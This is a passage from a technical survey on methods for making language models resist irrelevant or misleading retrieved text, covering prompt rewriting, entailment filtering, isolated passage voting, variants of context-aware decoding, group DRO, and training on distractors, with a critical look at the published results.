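A developer can delete a document after tracing a wrong answer to it, but a product that answers thousands of new questions needs a method that works without knowing the right answer. Several methods attempt this by altering the prompt, the choice of passages, or the model's scores for the next token, without changing the model's weights. Any of them can do harm by suppressing relevant, correct text, so a fair test has to include that case.

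### Instructions to ignore irrelevant text

The simplest remedy is to add a sentence to the prompt. Weston and Sukhbaatar (2023), in *System 2 Attention (is something you might need too)*, tested this on Llama-2-70B-chat, now an old model. Their trivia questions included a tentative opinion from the user, such as a guess that Johnny Depp plays in the band Dogstar (the correct answer is Keanu Reeves). These opinions cut accuracy from 82.0% to 62.8%, and adding "Answer in an unbiased way" raised it to 71.7%. Even with that instruction, the model was right only 38% of the time when the user suggested a wrong answer. On GSM-IC, a set of arithmetic problems with one irrelevant sentence each, an instruction to ignore irrelevant sentences brought no consistent improvement.

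When the user's guess was right, accuracy with the instruction was 92%, ten points higher than with no guess. The model still benefits from useful hints mainly because the instruction does too little to stop it from following hints of any kind.

Worked examples in the prompt can make the problem worse. In *Making Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Robust to Irrelevant Context*, Yoran, Wolfson and colleagues (2023) gave Llama-2-13B examples that included the top search result for each step. The model scored over two points lower on average than with examples that had no retrieved text, even though the test questions also came with top search results. The model apparently learned from the examples to rely on whatever passage it received. *Lost in the Noise* compares prompting with training, using newer models.

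### Rewriting the prompt

System 2 Attention removes the irrelevant text instead of asking the model to ignore it. It has two steps:

1. The model receives the prompt with an instruction to copy out only the relevant or unbiased part, along with the question.
2. The model answers from this new version and never sees the original.

In one GSM-IC problem, Mary has three times as much candy as Megan, who has 5 pieces, and then adds 10 more. The distractor is that Max has 1000 more books than Mary. Llama-2-70B-chat included the books in an equation and answered 328. Given a rewritten problem without Max, the model correctly answered 25. Rewriting raised accuracy from 51.7% to 61.3% on problems with on-topic distractors, and from 62.8% to 80.3% on the trivia questions with opinions.

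Rewriting the prompt seems to work better when the original is deleted. When Weston and Sukhbaatar kept the original prompt alongside the rewritten one, trivia accuracy fell from 80.3% to 74.5%. This fits the earlier result that Gemma 4 31B gained more from checking its work again after the Shakespeare extract was removed.

But deletion is risky when the text is useful. Rewriting removed the users' correct guesses as well as their wrong ones, so the model no longer gained from the correct ones. Losing a tentative guess matters little, but with retrieved documents the same mistake could delete the only passage that contains the answer. The opposite mistake is also likely, because a model that treats a hard negative as evidence will probably copy it into the new prompt. The 2023 tests used opinions and single sentences, which are easier to recognise as irrelevant than a page about nearly the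 right subject.

The extra computation depends mostly on how much text the model copies. Copying a short problem adds little, but copying a long relevant document is slow. Weston and Sukhbaatar also noticed that weaker models sometimes cut long passages short.

### Checking whether the passage supports the answer

Yoran and colleagues filter passages with an *entailment model*, a small model trained to judge whether one text follows from another. The main model answers twice, once with the retrieved passage and once without it. The system keeps the answer based on the passage if the entailment model gives a probability of at least 0.5 that the passage implies the question and answer taken together. Otherwise, it uses the answer given without the passage. For a question that takes several steps, the retrieved text must also support every intermediate answer.

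For example, Llama-2-13B could name the actor who plays Jason in *General Hospital* without search results, but it answered incorrectly when the search returned a passage about Jason Gerhardt, an actor known for playing Cooper Barrett. The filter should reject that passage because it does not imply anything about who plays Jason.

In these 2023 tests, adding the top Google result made Llama-2-13B less accurate on two of five datasets. The filter prevented those losses and most of the damage from random passages, which otherwise lowered scores by more than 10 points on average. But it also reduced the gain on the datasets where retrieval helped.

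Yoran and colleagues examined cases in which the entailment score was low but the passage had led to a correct answer. In about half of them, the passage supported the answer and the entailment model was wrong. In at least a third of the rest, the answer was correct but did not follow from the passage alone. Some of these answers probably combined the passage with parametric knowledge, which a strict filter prevents by discarding the passage.

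The filter also cannot detect a false passage. A page that gives John Hanes six Album of the Year awards does imply that answer, so the filter accepts it. Passages that nearly match the question are harder to filter than random text. On one dataset, 77% of the wrong answers that Yoran and colleagues checked appeared in the passage when it was a low-ranked search result, compared with 37% when it was random. In those cases, the entailment model has to detect that the passage mentions the name without answering the question.

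The method requires two answers per question and a pass through a model with 407 million parameters. It uses only the main model's text output, so it would work with a commercial service.

### Reading the documents separately

RobustRAG, described in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (2024), keeps a misleading passage from affecting how the model reads the others. It splits the passages into groups and has the model answer from each group alone. One version extracts keywords from these answers and gives the most frequent ones to the model to write a final answer. The other combines the groups' next-token predictions at every step.

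A simple vote shows why this can give a guarantee. Suppose each passage forms its own group, and the right answer has v votes while its closest rival has w. An attacker who alters m passages can move at most m votes from one to the other, so the right answer still wins if

v − w > 2m

With seven votes against one, the right answer still wins if any two passages are altered. Repetition within a page also has less influence. In the invented Norvale case, the company history named Erik Lund five times, but the history would get only one vote under this scheme.

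That would not be enough to fix the Norvale error. If the model answered "Lund" from the history and "Osei" from the branch page, the vote would be tied, and a second page about the parent company would give Lund the majority. The guarantee applies when there are a few bad passages among many good ones, but not when most of the search results are about the wrong thing and only one contains the answer.

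Separating passages can also prevent the model from reaching an answer that depends on facts from several correct passages, as Bob's birthplace did. Putting several passages in each group lets the model combine their facts, but then one bad passage affects the whole group. The system also has to generate an answer for every group, though it can do so in parallel and each prompt is shorter.

### Context-aware decoding

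The remaining methods leave the prompt alone and change the logits. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, introduced *context-aware decoding*. (They are a different team from the one that built GSM-IC.) At each token, the system runs the model with the context and again without it, then combines the two logits:

z_new = (1 + a) · z_context − a · z_alone

Setting a to 0 gives the ordinary output. A positive value strengthens the context's effect, a value between −1 and 0 weakens it, and −1 removes it.

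Shi, Han and colleagues used positive values to make models pay more attention to the context. In their example, a document lists Argentina's World Cup wins in 1978, 1986 and 2022, but LLaMA still answers that Argentina has won two. With the Tokyo prompt, the model instead pays too much attention to the context. The following logits are invented to illustrate the two cases. For the Tokyo prompt, "Beijing" and "Tokyo" have logits of 8 and 3 without the sentence about Japan, and 7.5 and 8 with it. For Argentina, "three" and "two" have logits of 3 and 8 without the document, and 7 and 7.5 with it.

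| a | Beijing (right) | Tokyo | Three (right) | Two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 7.75 | 5.5 | 5 | 7.75 |
| 0 | 7.5 | 8 | 7 | 7.5 |
| 0.5 | 7.25 | 10.5 | 9 | 7.25 |

When a is 0, both answers are wrong. At −0.5, the model answers "Beijing" again but relies even more on its outdated memory of Argentina. At 0.5, it gets the Argentina answer right, but the lead of "Tokyo" grows from 0.5 to 3.25. The model answers "Beijing" only if a is below about −0.09 and "three" only if a is above about 0.11, so no single value corrects both.

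#### What a fixed positive strength does

The original trial used a = 1 on NQ-Swap, a dataset in which the true answer in each document is replaced with another entity. LLaMA-30B's score rose from 9.6% to 37.7%. NQ-Swap counts the substituted answer as correct, so the score measures how often the model follows the altered document. *ClashEval* would count the same behaviour as an error whenever the model could have answered correctly without the document.

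The effect varied when the models were given the original, correct documents. LLaMA-30B improved from 23.8% to 34.0%, while the larger FLAN-T5 model fell from 85.5% to 82.5%. FLAN-T5 had seen this dataset in training and already used the documents well.

In *AdaCAD*, Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2024) edited documents to match the answers Llama-3-70B gave without them. On these documents, ordinary decoding scored 88.2% and context-aware decoding with a = 1 scored 64.0%. Adding context slightly changes many logits even when it agrees with the model's own answer, and context-aware decoding enlarges those changes.

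Some of this damage affects the form of the answer more than its content. Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware*, found that strong positive settings made Qwen2.5-7B stop early, so "Greenland shark" became "Greenland", while Llama-3-8B kept copying from the document after giving the answer. Exact-match scoring, which these studies use, counts both as wrong.

### Choosing the strength for each token

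AdaCAD, the method that Wang, Prasad and colleagues proposed, sets a separately for every token. It uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the model's predictions with the context (P) and without it (Q):

JSD = H(M) − ½H(P) − ½H(Q), where M = ½(P + Q)

H is the entropy in bits, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. The divergence is 0 if the predictions are identical and 1 if they have no possible token in common. AdaCAD sets a equal to the divergence, so the adjustment nearly disappears when the context barely changes the prediction.

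On the documents that agreed with Llama-3-70B, AdaCAD scored 86.4%, avoiding most of the 24-point loss. With Llama-3-8B, it averaged 62.6% over five datasets, compared with 59.2% for a fixed strength tuned for each dataset and 62.9% for ordinary decoding. Across the four main models, AdaCAD's reported gain over ordinary decoding is 2.4 points, but this falls to about 0.2 without NQ-Swap, so most of the benefit comes from following planted answers more often.

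AdaCAD also never sets *a* below zero. If the two cities are the only candidates, the divergence for the Tokyo prompt is 0.39, and AdaCAD raises "Tokyo" to about 10.0 and lowers "Beijing" to 7.3. A large divergence shows that the context changed the prediction, but the context may still be wrong.

Other methods use different signals. *Discerning and Resolving Knowledge Conflicts through Adaptive Decoding with Contextual Information-Entropy Constraint* (2024) uses entropy to detect a conflict, and *CoCoA* (2025) adds measures of confidence. Jiang and colleagues point out that these methods also assume that the context is trustworthy. When a document falsely gave Lyon as the capital of France, all of them produced the answer "Lyon".

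#### Letting the strength go negative

Jiang and colleagues' own method, Adaptive Regime Routing (ARR), sets the size of *a* from the divergence and its sign from the model's confidence. The sign is positive if the most probable token has a higher probability with the context than without it, and negative otherwise.

For the Tokyo prompt, the top probability is 0.99 without the context and 0.62 with it, so a is −0.39 and "Beijing" scores higher, 7.7 to 6.0. But the Argentina prompt produces the same two top probabilities, so ARR moves back towards memory and answers "two", whereas AdaCAD would correctly answer "three". Confidence helps show which source is right, but a model can be very confident in an outdated fact.

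Jiang and colleagues tested both kinds of error. They first checked which facts each model had learned by asking about every fact in three ways, then paired the facts with correct or altered documents. The table shows exact-match scores for two of their four main models.

| Model and setting | Memory wrong, document right | Memory right, document wrong | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, a = −0.25 | 71% | 18% | 82% |
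| Llama-3-8B, a = 0 | 59.5% | 4.5% | 64.8% |
| Llama-3-8B, a = 1 | 21.8% | 0.8% | 21.3% |
| Llama-3-8B, ARR | 75.0% | 33.3% | 76.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, a = −0.25 | 73% | 4% | 87% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, a = 0 | 89.5% | 1.0% | 86.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, a = 1 | 25.8% | 0.3% | 36.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ARR | 85.8% | 15.8% | 88.3% |

For Qwen, a fixed setting of −0.25 raised the score by three points when the documents were wrong and lowered it by over 16 when they were right. ARR balanced gains and losses much better, but models using it still accepted most of the wrong documents. Three of the four models were also slightly worse at learning from right documents with ARR than with ordinary decoding, despite the claim that ARR loses nothing there. On Natural Questions, an ordinary dataset with correct documents, ARR lowered Qwen's score from 60.4% to 48.4%, though it raised the score on another such dataset by nearly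 six points.

The test may also favour a rule based on confidence, because Jiang and colleagues left out facts that a model got right with some wordings and wrong with others. The model's confidence is probably hardest to interpret for those facts.

#### Switching between memory and context

*No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* (Tao and Agrawal, 2026) introduces NWCAD, a method that usually chooses between the logits computed with the document and those computed without it. It uses the logits without the document if the two predictions are similar and the model is confident without the document. Otherwise it uses the logits with the document, or a blend of the two for 1 to 2% of tokens. In one case, a model correctly answered without a document that the United States normalised relations with China on 1 January 1979. A document that mentioned an announcement in 1978 changed its answer to 1978,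 and NWCAD restored the original.

The required similarity between predictions is adjustable, and the researchers measured its effect on Llama-3.1-8B using only the first stage of the method, without the blend. The first two columns cover questions that the model answered correctly and confidently on its own.

| Maximum divergence for using memory | Right with a document restating the answer | Right with a distractor | Right with a document the model needed |
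|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 94.6% | 78.6% | 90.2% |
| 0.3 | 96.8% | 87.6% | 83.3% |
| 0.5 | 99.0% | 94.4% | 45.5% |

The most protective setting made the model ignore more than half of the documents it needed. Tao and Agrawal chose a setting of 0.3 and added the second stage, and they report that this stage raised the last figure to 97.1%. They tuned the settings on these same questions, so the scores are probably somewhat too high.

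The reported results for NWCAD on the full set of distractors are inconsistent. In the main table, NWCAD scores 66.0% with Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 36.2% for ordinary decoding with the document and 60.4% without it. But the same configuration scores 30.0% in a sweep of the settings. In a smaller test on 100 questions, NWCAD scores 31%, compared with 29% for ordinary decoding with the document and 50% without it. The first result would be a major improvement, but the other two would mean that NWCAD hardly helps against distractors.

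Comparisons with rival methods are also sensitive to implementation details. CoCoA's released code prevents the model from ending its answer too soon. When Tao and Agrawal removed that restriction, CoCoA's score on the distractors rose from 17.6% to 64.6%, nearly equal to NWCAD's best score.

When given distractors, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.2 both abandoned some correct answers that they had given without documents. When given helpful documents, they corrected wrong ones. The prompt told the models to answer "using only the references above", so they may have abandoned some correct answers because the document didn't contain them.

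### The cost of running the model twice

Context-aware decoding runs the model twice for each new token, once with the context and once without it. *Context-aware Decoding Reduces Hallucination in Query-focused Summarization* (2023) calculates that, for a context of c tokens, a question of x and an answer of y, this raises the amount of processing from c + x + y to c + 2x + 2y. With 10,000 tokens of documents, a 50-token question and a 200-token answer, the increase is about 2%. It approaches 100% as the context gets shorter. *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) gives a rougher estimate of twice the computation of ordinary decoding, based on the two passes per token.

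Limited access to the model is a bigger obstacle than computation. All of these decoding methods need the full set of logits, which many commercial services do not provide, and switching off entrainment heads requires access to the model's internals. Tao and Agrawal measured the problem in GPT-5.2 but could not try their remedy on it for this reason. A developer using such a service can still rewrite the prompt, filter the passages or have the model read them separately.

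## Training models to ignore irrelevant cues

Training tries to teach a model once which cues to ignore, whereas remedies that leave its weights unchanged must be applied to every prompt. Researchers first developed these training methods for classifiers, which choose from a short list of labels.

### Methods built for classifiers

The simplest method is to change the training data so that the spurious cue no longer predicts the right answer. If the cue matches the right answer in 95% of examples, a researcher can collect or duplicate exceptions until the cue matches in only half. Researchers can also add counterfactual edits of the examples, each labeled correctly for the edited text.

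*Group distributionally robust optimisation* (group DRO) changes what the training minimises. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, sort the training examples into groups by label and spurious feature. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all examples, so a small group has little influence. Group DRO minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

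min_θ max_g L_g(θ)

Here θ stands for the model's weights and L_g for the average loss on group g.

This example again uses the causal cue that is right 80% of the time and the spurious cue that is right 95% of the time. Because the two possible answers are symmetrical, it is enough to divide the examples into those where the spurious cue is right and those where it is wrong. The losses are in bits.

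| Cues used | Loss where spurious cue is right (95% of examples) | Loss where it is wrong (5%) | Average | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal only | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Spurious only | 0.07 | 4.32 | 0.29 | 4.32 |
| Both | 0.07 | 3.27 | 0.23 | 3.27 |

Ordinary training favours a predictor that uses both the causal and the spurious cue, while group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) favours one that uses only the causal cue. Ignoring the spurious cue lowers accuracy on the original distribution from 95% to 80%, so it is worthwhile only if that cue will stop being predictive.

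Sagawa and colleagues tested the method on two image datasets and on MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. In the Waterbirds images, most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land. In the CelebA photographs, few of the blond people are men. In MultiNLI, pairs containing words such as "never" are usually labeled as contradictions. The table gives test accuracy.

| | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
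|---|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 4,795 | 162,770 | 206,175 |
| Examples in the smallest group | 56 | 1,387 | 1,521 |
| Ordinary training, average | 97.3% | 94.8% | 82.5% |
| Ordinary training, worst group | 60.0% | 41.1% | 65.7% |
| Group DRO, worst group | 76.9% | 41.1% | 66.4% |
| Group DRO stopped early, worst group | 86.0% | 88.3% | 77.7% |
| Group DRO stopped early, average | 93.2% | 91.8% | 81.4% |

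Group DRO, which minimises the loss of the worst-performing group, barely helped on two of the three datasets when training ran to the end. A large network can memorise its training examples, including those that break the spurious correlation. The loss then approaches zero in every group, so minimising the highest one changes little. Stopping early prevents this. A strong penalty on large weights also worked for the images, but not for BERT on MultiNLI.

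Last-layer retraining assumes that ordinary training has already taught the network the core feature, and that only the final layer gives the spurious one too much weight. The method keeps the rest of the network fixed and fits a new final layer to a small dataset with groups of equal size. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) presents this as enough. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) report that it can improve the worst group's accuracy but leaves the model susceptible to spurious correlations. They also examined how well it applies to realistic medical data.

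The assumption should hold if the network has learned the true rule alongside the shortcut, as in LaBonte and Muthukumar's preliminary evidence, because a new final layer could then favour the rule. But if the shortcut has kept the network from learning the core feature at all, retraining the final layer can't recover it.

### Why text rarely comes with groups

Group DRO requires a group label for every training example, and last-layer retraining requires one for every example in its balanced set. Sagawa and colleagues used four or six groups in their main experiments and 64 in a supplementary one. A language model has a vocabulary of perhaps 100,000 tokens, so grouping examples by next token and twenty yes-or-no features of the prompt would give about 100 billion groups, nearly all with no examples.

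Labeling groups also requires someone to have thought of the spurious feature, and few people would think of the link from Honda to the Japanese language. *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation* (2024) belongs to a line of work that tries to do without group labels. Such methods must infer the groups from something else, and the inferred groups may not match the spurious feature.

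For narrow tasks, the patterns that Ravuru and Srivastava's program discovers could supply the labels, but that approach is unlikely to scale to a chatbot. Developers of language models have mostly put distractors into the training prompts instead and rewarded the right answer, without specifying what kind of distractor each one is.

### Training on distractors

Besides filtering passages, Yoran and colleagues fine-tuned models on a mixture of relevant and irrelevant passages to teach them when to use retrieval. The models became more robust to irrelevant passages and performed better overall, including on questions that take several searches. The mixture is essential because a model trained only on irrelevant passages could minimise its loss by ignoring every passage, while one trained only on relevant ones could learn to trust them all.

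A program writes the arithmetic problems in GSM-DC, so Yang and colleagues could control the distractors exactly. They trained Llama-3.2-1B on 30,000 problems of up to 15 steps and tested it on problems of up to 22 steps. The table shows how often every step was correct.

| Distractors in training | Up to 15 steps, with distractors | 16 to 22 steps, with distractors | Up to 15 steps, none | 16 to 22 steps, none |
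|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.9% | 13.2% | 82.0% | 17.1% |
| Few | 64.8% | 6.9% | 67.3% | 7.1% |
| Medium | 65.8% | 7.2% | 69.4% | 10.0% |
| Many | 78.0% | 18.6% | 82.3% | 19.9% |
| Mixture of levels | 73.2% | 15.3% | 78.1% | 15.6% |

Training with many distractors more than doubled accuracy on problems that contained distractors and were of lengths seen in training. It did not reduce accuracy on problems without distractors, and it gave the best results on longer problems.

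The other results are harder to explain. Training with a few distractors reduced accuracy on clean problems from 82.0% to 67.3%, but training with many did not. Perhaps the training sets differed in some other way, or the result varies a lot from one training run to the next. Yang and colleagues conclude that difficulty matters more than variety, because training on the mixture did worse than training with many distractors alone. But the mixture contained fewer of the hard examples, so the comparison doesn't separate the effects of difficulty and variety.

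The gain on longer problems was narrow too, at least for the model trained on the mixture. At 16 steps it scored 33.3% with distractors, against 22.0% for the model trained without any. Over 17 to 22 steps, both averaged about 12%. All the problems came from one program, so "beyond the training distribution" here means longer chains of reasoning, not a new kind of distractor such as a web page about a closely related subject.

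Yang and colleagues got larger gains by checking a model's reasoning as it proceeds. They trained a *process reward model*, which scores partial solutions, on reasoning that they had corrupted with irrelevant material or arithmetic errors. A search then extends only the partial solutions with the highest scores. For the model trained with many distractors, accuracy on the longer problems rose from 18.6% to 24.2%, while accuracy on problems of familiar length rose by only 1.5 points. The search generates and scores several candidates at every step, so the method works partly while the model is answering, not only through training.

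The form of the solution may matter as much as the training problems. In *DAGGER* (2026), models write a solution as a graph with explicit nodes for distractors. This format made them more robust even though nobody had added distractors to the training problems. The models had still seen some distractors in training, since the problems contained 0.21 on average and a few contained as many as ten.

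### Rewarding the right source

Real prompts are more varied than generated arithmetic. *Lost in the Noise* reports the NoisyBench tests and also compares several remedies, using a training set called NoisyInstruct. Each prompt in the set contains a question, either alone or with a helpful hint, a distractor, or both.

*Supervised fine-tuning* trains a model to reproduce a given answer. *Reinforcement learning* has the model write its own answers and makes the rewarded ones more likely. The version used here, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), has the model answer each question several times and favours the answers that score above the average for that question.

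An outcome reward depends only on the final answer. The paper's addition, called the rationale-aware reward, gives further credit if the model copies or paraphrases the helpful material into a marked part of its reasoning. Another language model compares that part with the known useful text and awards 1 or 0. Suppose that a model makes four attempts at a question and that the two rewards are simply added:

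| Attempt | Right answer | Right source | Outcome reward | Combined reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | yes | no | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | no | yes | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | no | no | 0 | 0 |

With the outcome reward alone, training favours the first two attempts equally, although the second may have been a lucky guess or an answer from memory. The combined reward favours the first attempt over all the others.

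#### The published gains

The next table shows the results for Qwen3-4B. The published averages are harmonic means over the 11 datasets, and the ordinary averages are recalculated from the same scores.

| Remedy | Random documents, published | Ordinary | Random chats, published | Ordinary | Hard negatives, published | Ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.7 | 46.6 | 34.8 | 43.0 | 24.6 | 34.4 |
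| Prompting | 34.8 | 46.6 | 32.6 | 42.8 | 25.0 | 35.5 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 21.2 | 31.9 | 21.7 | 25.9 | 16.7 | 25.2 |
| Outcome reward | 38.1 | 47.7 | 39.2 | 45.0 | 31.5 | 40.8 |
| Outcome and rationale rewards | 55.5 | 51.0 | 40.8 | 47.5 | 33.4 | 42.9 |

The most impressive figure, a harmonic mean of 55.5, can't be right, because a harmonic mean never exceeds the ordinary mean of the same numbers, which is 51.0 here. The harmonic mean of the printed scores is 44.6, so the improvement over no remedy is about 25%, not the published 55%.

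Much of the remaining gain comes from one dataset of reasoning puzzles, BBEH-Mini, where the model scored 15.9 with the outcome reward alone and 33.4 with both rewards. The same model scored only about 22 on this dataset with the other kinds of distractor. Without BBEH-Mini, the rationale reward adds 1.9 points to the ordinary average for random documents. On all 11 datasets, it adds 2.5 points with random chats and 2.1 with hard negatives. A fairer summary is that the rationale reward adds about two points beyond the outcome reward. For the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B, the two rewards together raised the published averages by only 2 to 7% compared with no remedy.

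For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, very low scores on one customer-service dataset again distort the published average, which is a harmonic mean. With random documents, supervised fine-tuning lowered the published average from 11.6 to 8.9 but raised the ordinary average from 36.2 to 41.3. With hard negatives, both rewards together raised the published average by 306% and the ordinary average by 58%.

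The broad ranking still holds for Qwen3-4B, where prompting did little, supervised fine-tuning hurt performance, and reinforcement learning helped. *Lost in the Noise* attributes the harm from fine-tuning to catastrophic forgetting, in which new training erases old abilities. Fine-tuning worked well in GSM-DC, where the same program generated the training and test problems, so the failure here may have more to do with the training answers or the breadth of the tests than with supervised learning itself.

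The table of remedies also doesn't give the trained models' scores on problems without distractors, so some of the gain could be general improvement. Qwen3-4B's score on the competition mathematics problems rose from 18.7 to 27.7 with the outcome reward, but practice at reasoning might have raised its score on clean problems as much. The share of reasoning traces that followed a distractor fell during training with the rationale reward, which is some direct evidence of better filtering. That reward, however, requires someone to know which text is useful for each training question, much as group DRO requires someone to know the groups.

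#### When the reward has a spurious cue

The reward can also depend on an irrelevant feature. Developers often use a *reward model*, a network trained on pairs of answers to predict which one people prefer. A standard formula for the probability that answer A beats answer B, given their scores r_A and r_B, is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

If people choose the longer of two answers 60% of the time, and the reward model learns nothing else, it will score the longer answer higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Reinforcement learning can then raise the score by making answers longer, whether or not they get better.

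Length isn't a purely spurious cue, because a fuller answer is sometimes better. A counterfactual edit, such as padding an answer with repetition, could separate length from quality by showing whether the score still rises. Similar edits could show whether reward models use the apologetic refusals that Ravuru and Srivastava found in preference data. It would be worth running the same test on the language model that awarded the points in *Lost in the Noise*, because a model trained on those points could learn to produce any cue that raises them.

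### Reliance on context during instruction tuning

Training can unintentionally change how much a model relies on its prompt. *Instruction tuning* fine-tunes a model that continues text so that it follows requests. Many of its examples include a passage to work from, so one might expect it to make models rely more on the prompt.

Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024) found in *Context-Parametric Inversion* that instruction tuning makes models more likely to follow prompts that conflict with what they have learned, but only at first. They tuned Llama-2-7B, Pythia-6.9B and Mistral-7B on three common instruction datasets and repeatedly tested them on such prompts. The tests included 500 altered biographies, 400 questions about invented world events, and instructions to end a famous quotation with the wrong word. On one dataset, Llama-2-7B followed the prompt in about 30% of cases before tuning,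 60% at its peak and 35% later. The peak came well before the model had seen all the training data once, while scores on standard benchmarks kept rising.

The proposed explanation depends on two kinds of training example. In the first, the model needs the passage to answer the question, as when it is asked which instrument someone called Emmy played and the passage mentions that Emmy loved playing the violin. In the second, the model may have learned the answer before tuning, as when the passage is about Einstein. Early in tuning, examples of the first kind have a high loss and push the model towards using the passage. Once the model handles those well, examples of the second kind supply more of the training signal, and the model can reduce their loss further by relying on what it learned before tuning.

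The size of the signal makes this plausible. As in gradient starvation, the signal shrinks in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability of the right token. Suppose p rises from 0.1 to 0.98 for the Emmy example and from 0.6 to 0.9 for the Einstein example. The signal from the Emmy example is then more than twice that from the Einstein example at the start (0.9 against 0.4), but only a fifth of it at the end (0.02 against 0.1).

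Goyal and colleagues ruled out some simpler explanations. The fall persisted when they removed facts that appeared in both the training data and the tests, and when they tuned only on the roughly 30% of one dataset that included context. They proved that the rise and fall occurs in a one-layer transformer under simplifying assumptions. In the real models, attention to the context also rose and fell, though they don't claim that this caused the change in answers.

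Two remedies had limited success. Adding question-and-answer examples with altered facts made models follow the prompt more on similar questions, but not on other tasks, such as the quotations. Updating only the query and key matrices, the parts of an attention head that determine how much weight it gives each token, helped on some tasks but could lower benchmark scores.

Part of the problem may come from the format and mix of the training data. In *On the Loss of Context Awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025) trace the loss of context awareness to the chat format that wraps a user's message. In an earlier version of the paper, they report that few examples in three instruction datasets depended on the supplied context. Marking those examples with a special token during training, and using the token again during testing, made the models better at finding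 information in a passage. *Instruction Tuning with and without Context* found that models trained with supplied context attend to it more and rely less on knowledge stored in their parameters.

#### Is the fall a fault?

In Goyal and colleagues' tests, a model succeeds when it follows a fictional passage, but for someone who wants models to resist false documents, that would be a failure. *Rewired or Gated?* (2026) found that in three model families, instruction-tuned models followed a bare false statement much less often than their base versions did, which the study considers the better-calibrated response. The difference nearly disappeared when the models were given a coherent false passage. Tuning had therefore taught them to doubt unsupported contradictions, but not well-written ones, which are more dangerous in retrieval.

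The direction of tuning's effect also varies between models. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) found that base models were generally at least as likely as tuned ones to follow contradictory context, but the tuned version of Qwen3-8B agreed with the prompt 18.1% more than its base version.

Instruction tuning seems to help more consistently when the context is merely irrelevant. Liu and Chu found that it cut the average loss of accuracy by 40 to 70% in three model families, but did not eliminate the loss in any of them. This improvement did not require adding distractors to the training data, so researchers who propose a new training method should show that it improves on ordinary instruction tuning, not just on the base model.

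### Learning from examples that share a spurious feature

Models can also learn a task from worked examples in the prompt, with no change to their weights. This is called *in-context learning*, and the examples may contain a spurious feature too. If every favourable review in the prompt mentions pizza, the model has to infer that mentioning pizza doesn't make a review favourable.

Harutyunyan, Darbinyan and colleagues (2024), in *In-context Learning in Presence of Spurious Correlations*, tried to train a transformer to ignore irrelevant cues. The model had 80 million parameters and received images of birds as vectors from another network, so the experiment tests the idea without testing a language model. Each training sequence contained up to 512 labeled Waterbirds examples, followed by a bird to classify.

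The obvious method failed in two ways. The task was always the same, so the model memorised it and ignored the examples. Its worst-group accuracy was about the same with two examples as with 512. The background also predicted the label in both the examples and the final question, so nothing discouraged the model from using it.

Harutyunyan and colleagues corrected each problem separately:

- They shuffled the order of the numbers in the image vectors, differently for each sequence. A memorised rule then no longer worked, and the model had to learn from the examples.
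- They kept the correlation between bird and background in the examples but removed it from the questions. A model that relied on the background would get many questions wrong.

The resulting model matched or beat group DRO on this task for most prompt lengths. However, the evidence suggests that it had learned to discard one particular background signal instead of learning how to recognise a spurious feature, as the researchers wanted. When they added a strong background signal to the image vectors, its accuracy was 100% on the majority groups and 0% on the minority groups. When they asked it to classify the background, so that the bird became the misleading feature, its worst-group accuracy was 9.3%. It could still learn new tasks that had no spurious feature.

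Results improved when the researchers trained on many pairs of species and, for a minority of the images in each class, replaced some features with those of the other class. This model handled species it had never seen and outperformed the standard methods on Waterbirds without having trained on it. It still failed completely with the strong background signal, though its performance held up until the added signal reached about 40% of the typical size of an image vector.

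The same limit probably applies to language models trained on distractors. A model may learn to ignore the kinds of distractor in its training set but still be misled by others, so a fair test should use a kind that was left out of training, such as outdated pages, and not just new examples of a kind the model has seen. Harutyunyan and colleagues also had to know the spurious feature to build their training questions, which is easy with synthetic data because researchers add the feature themselves.

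### The cost of resisting a document

*Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025) measures how well models use right documents and resist wrong ones after training. It compares ordinary reinforcement learning with Knowledgeable-R1, which also reinforces answers from the model's own knowledge. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B with different shares of wrong documents.

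| Wrong documents in training | Method | Accuracy with a right document | Accuracy with a wrong document |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | Documents in the prompt | 65.7% | 13.5% |
| 1% | Ordinary | 73.6% | 14.3% |
| 1% | Knowledgeable-R1 | 72.1% | 17.3% |
| 25% | Ordinary | 74.9% | 20.0% |
| 25% | Knowledgeable-R1 | 73.8% | 29.3% |
| 50% | Ordinary | 77.6% | 26.9% |
| 50% | Knowledgeable-R1 | 75.1% | 43.9% |

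The paper argues from the 1% rows that the method teaches the model to recognise unreliable documents, and not merely how common they are. But the improvement in those rows is only three points, and resistance to wrong documents grew a great deal as they became more common in training, so their proportion clearly matters. More surprisingly, both methods in this experiment also used right documents better after training with more wrong ones.

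The choice of method does involve a trade. In the 50% rows, Knowledgeable-R1 gives up 2.5 points when the document is right and gains 17.0 when it is wrong. If f is the share of wrong documents in use, the two methods are equally accurate when

2.5(1 − f) = 17.0f

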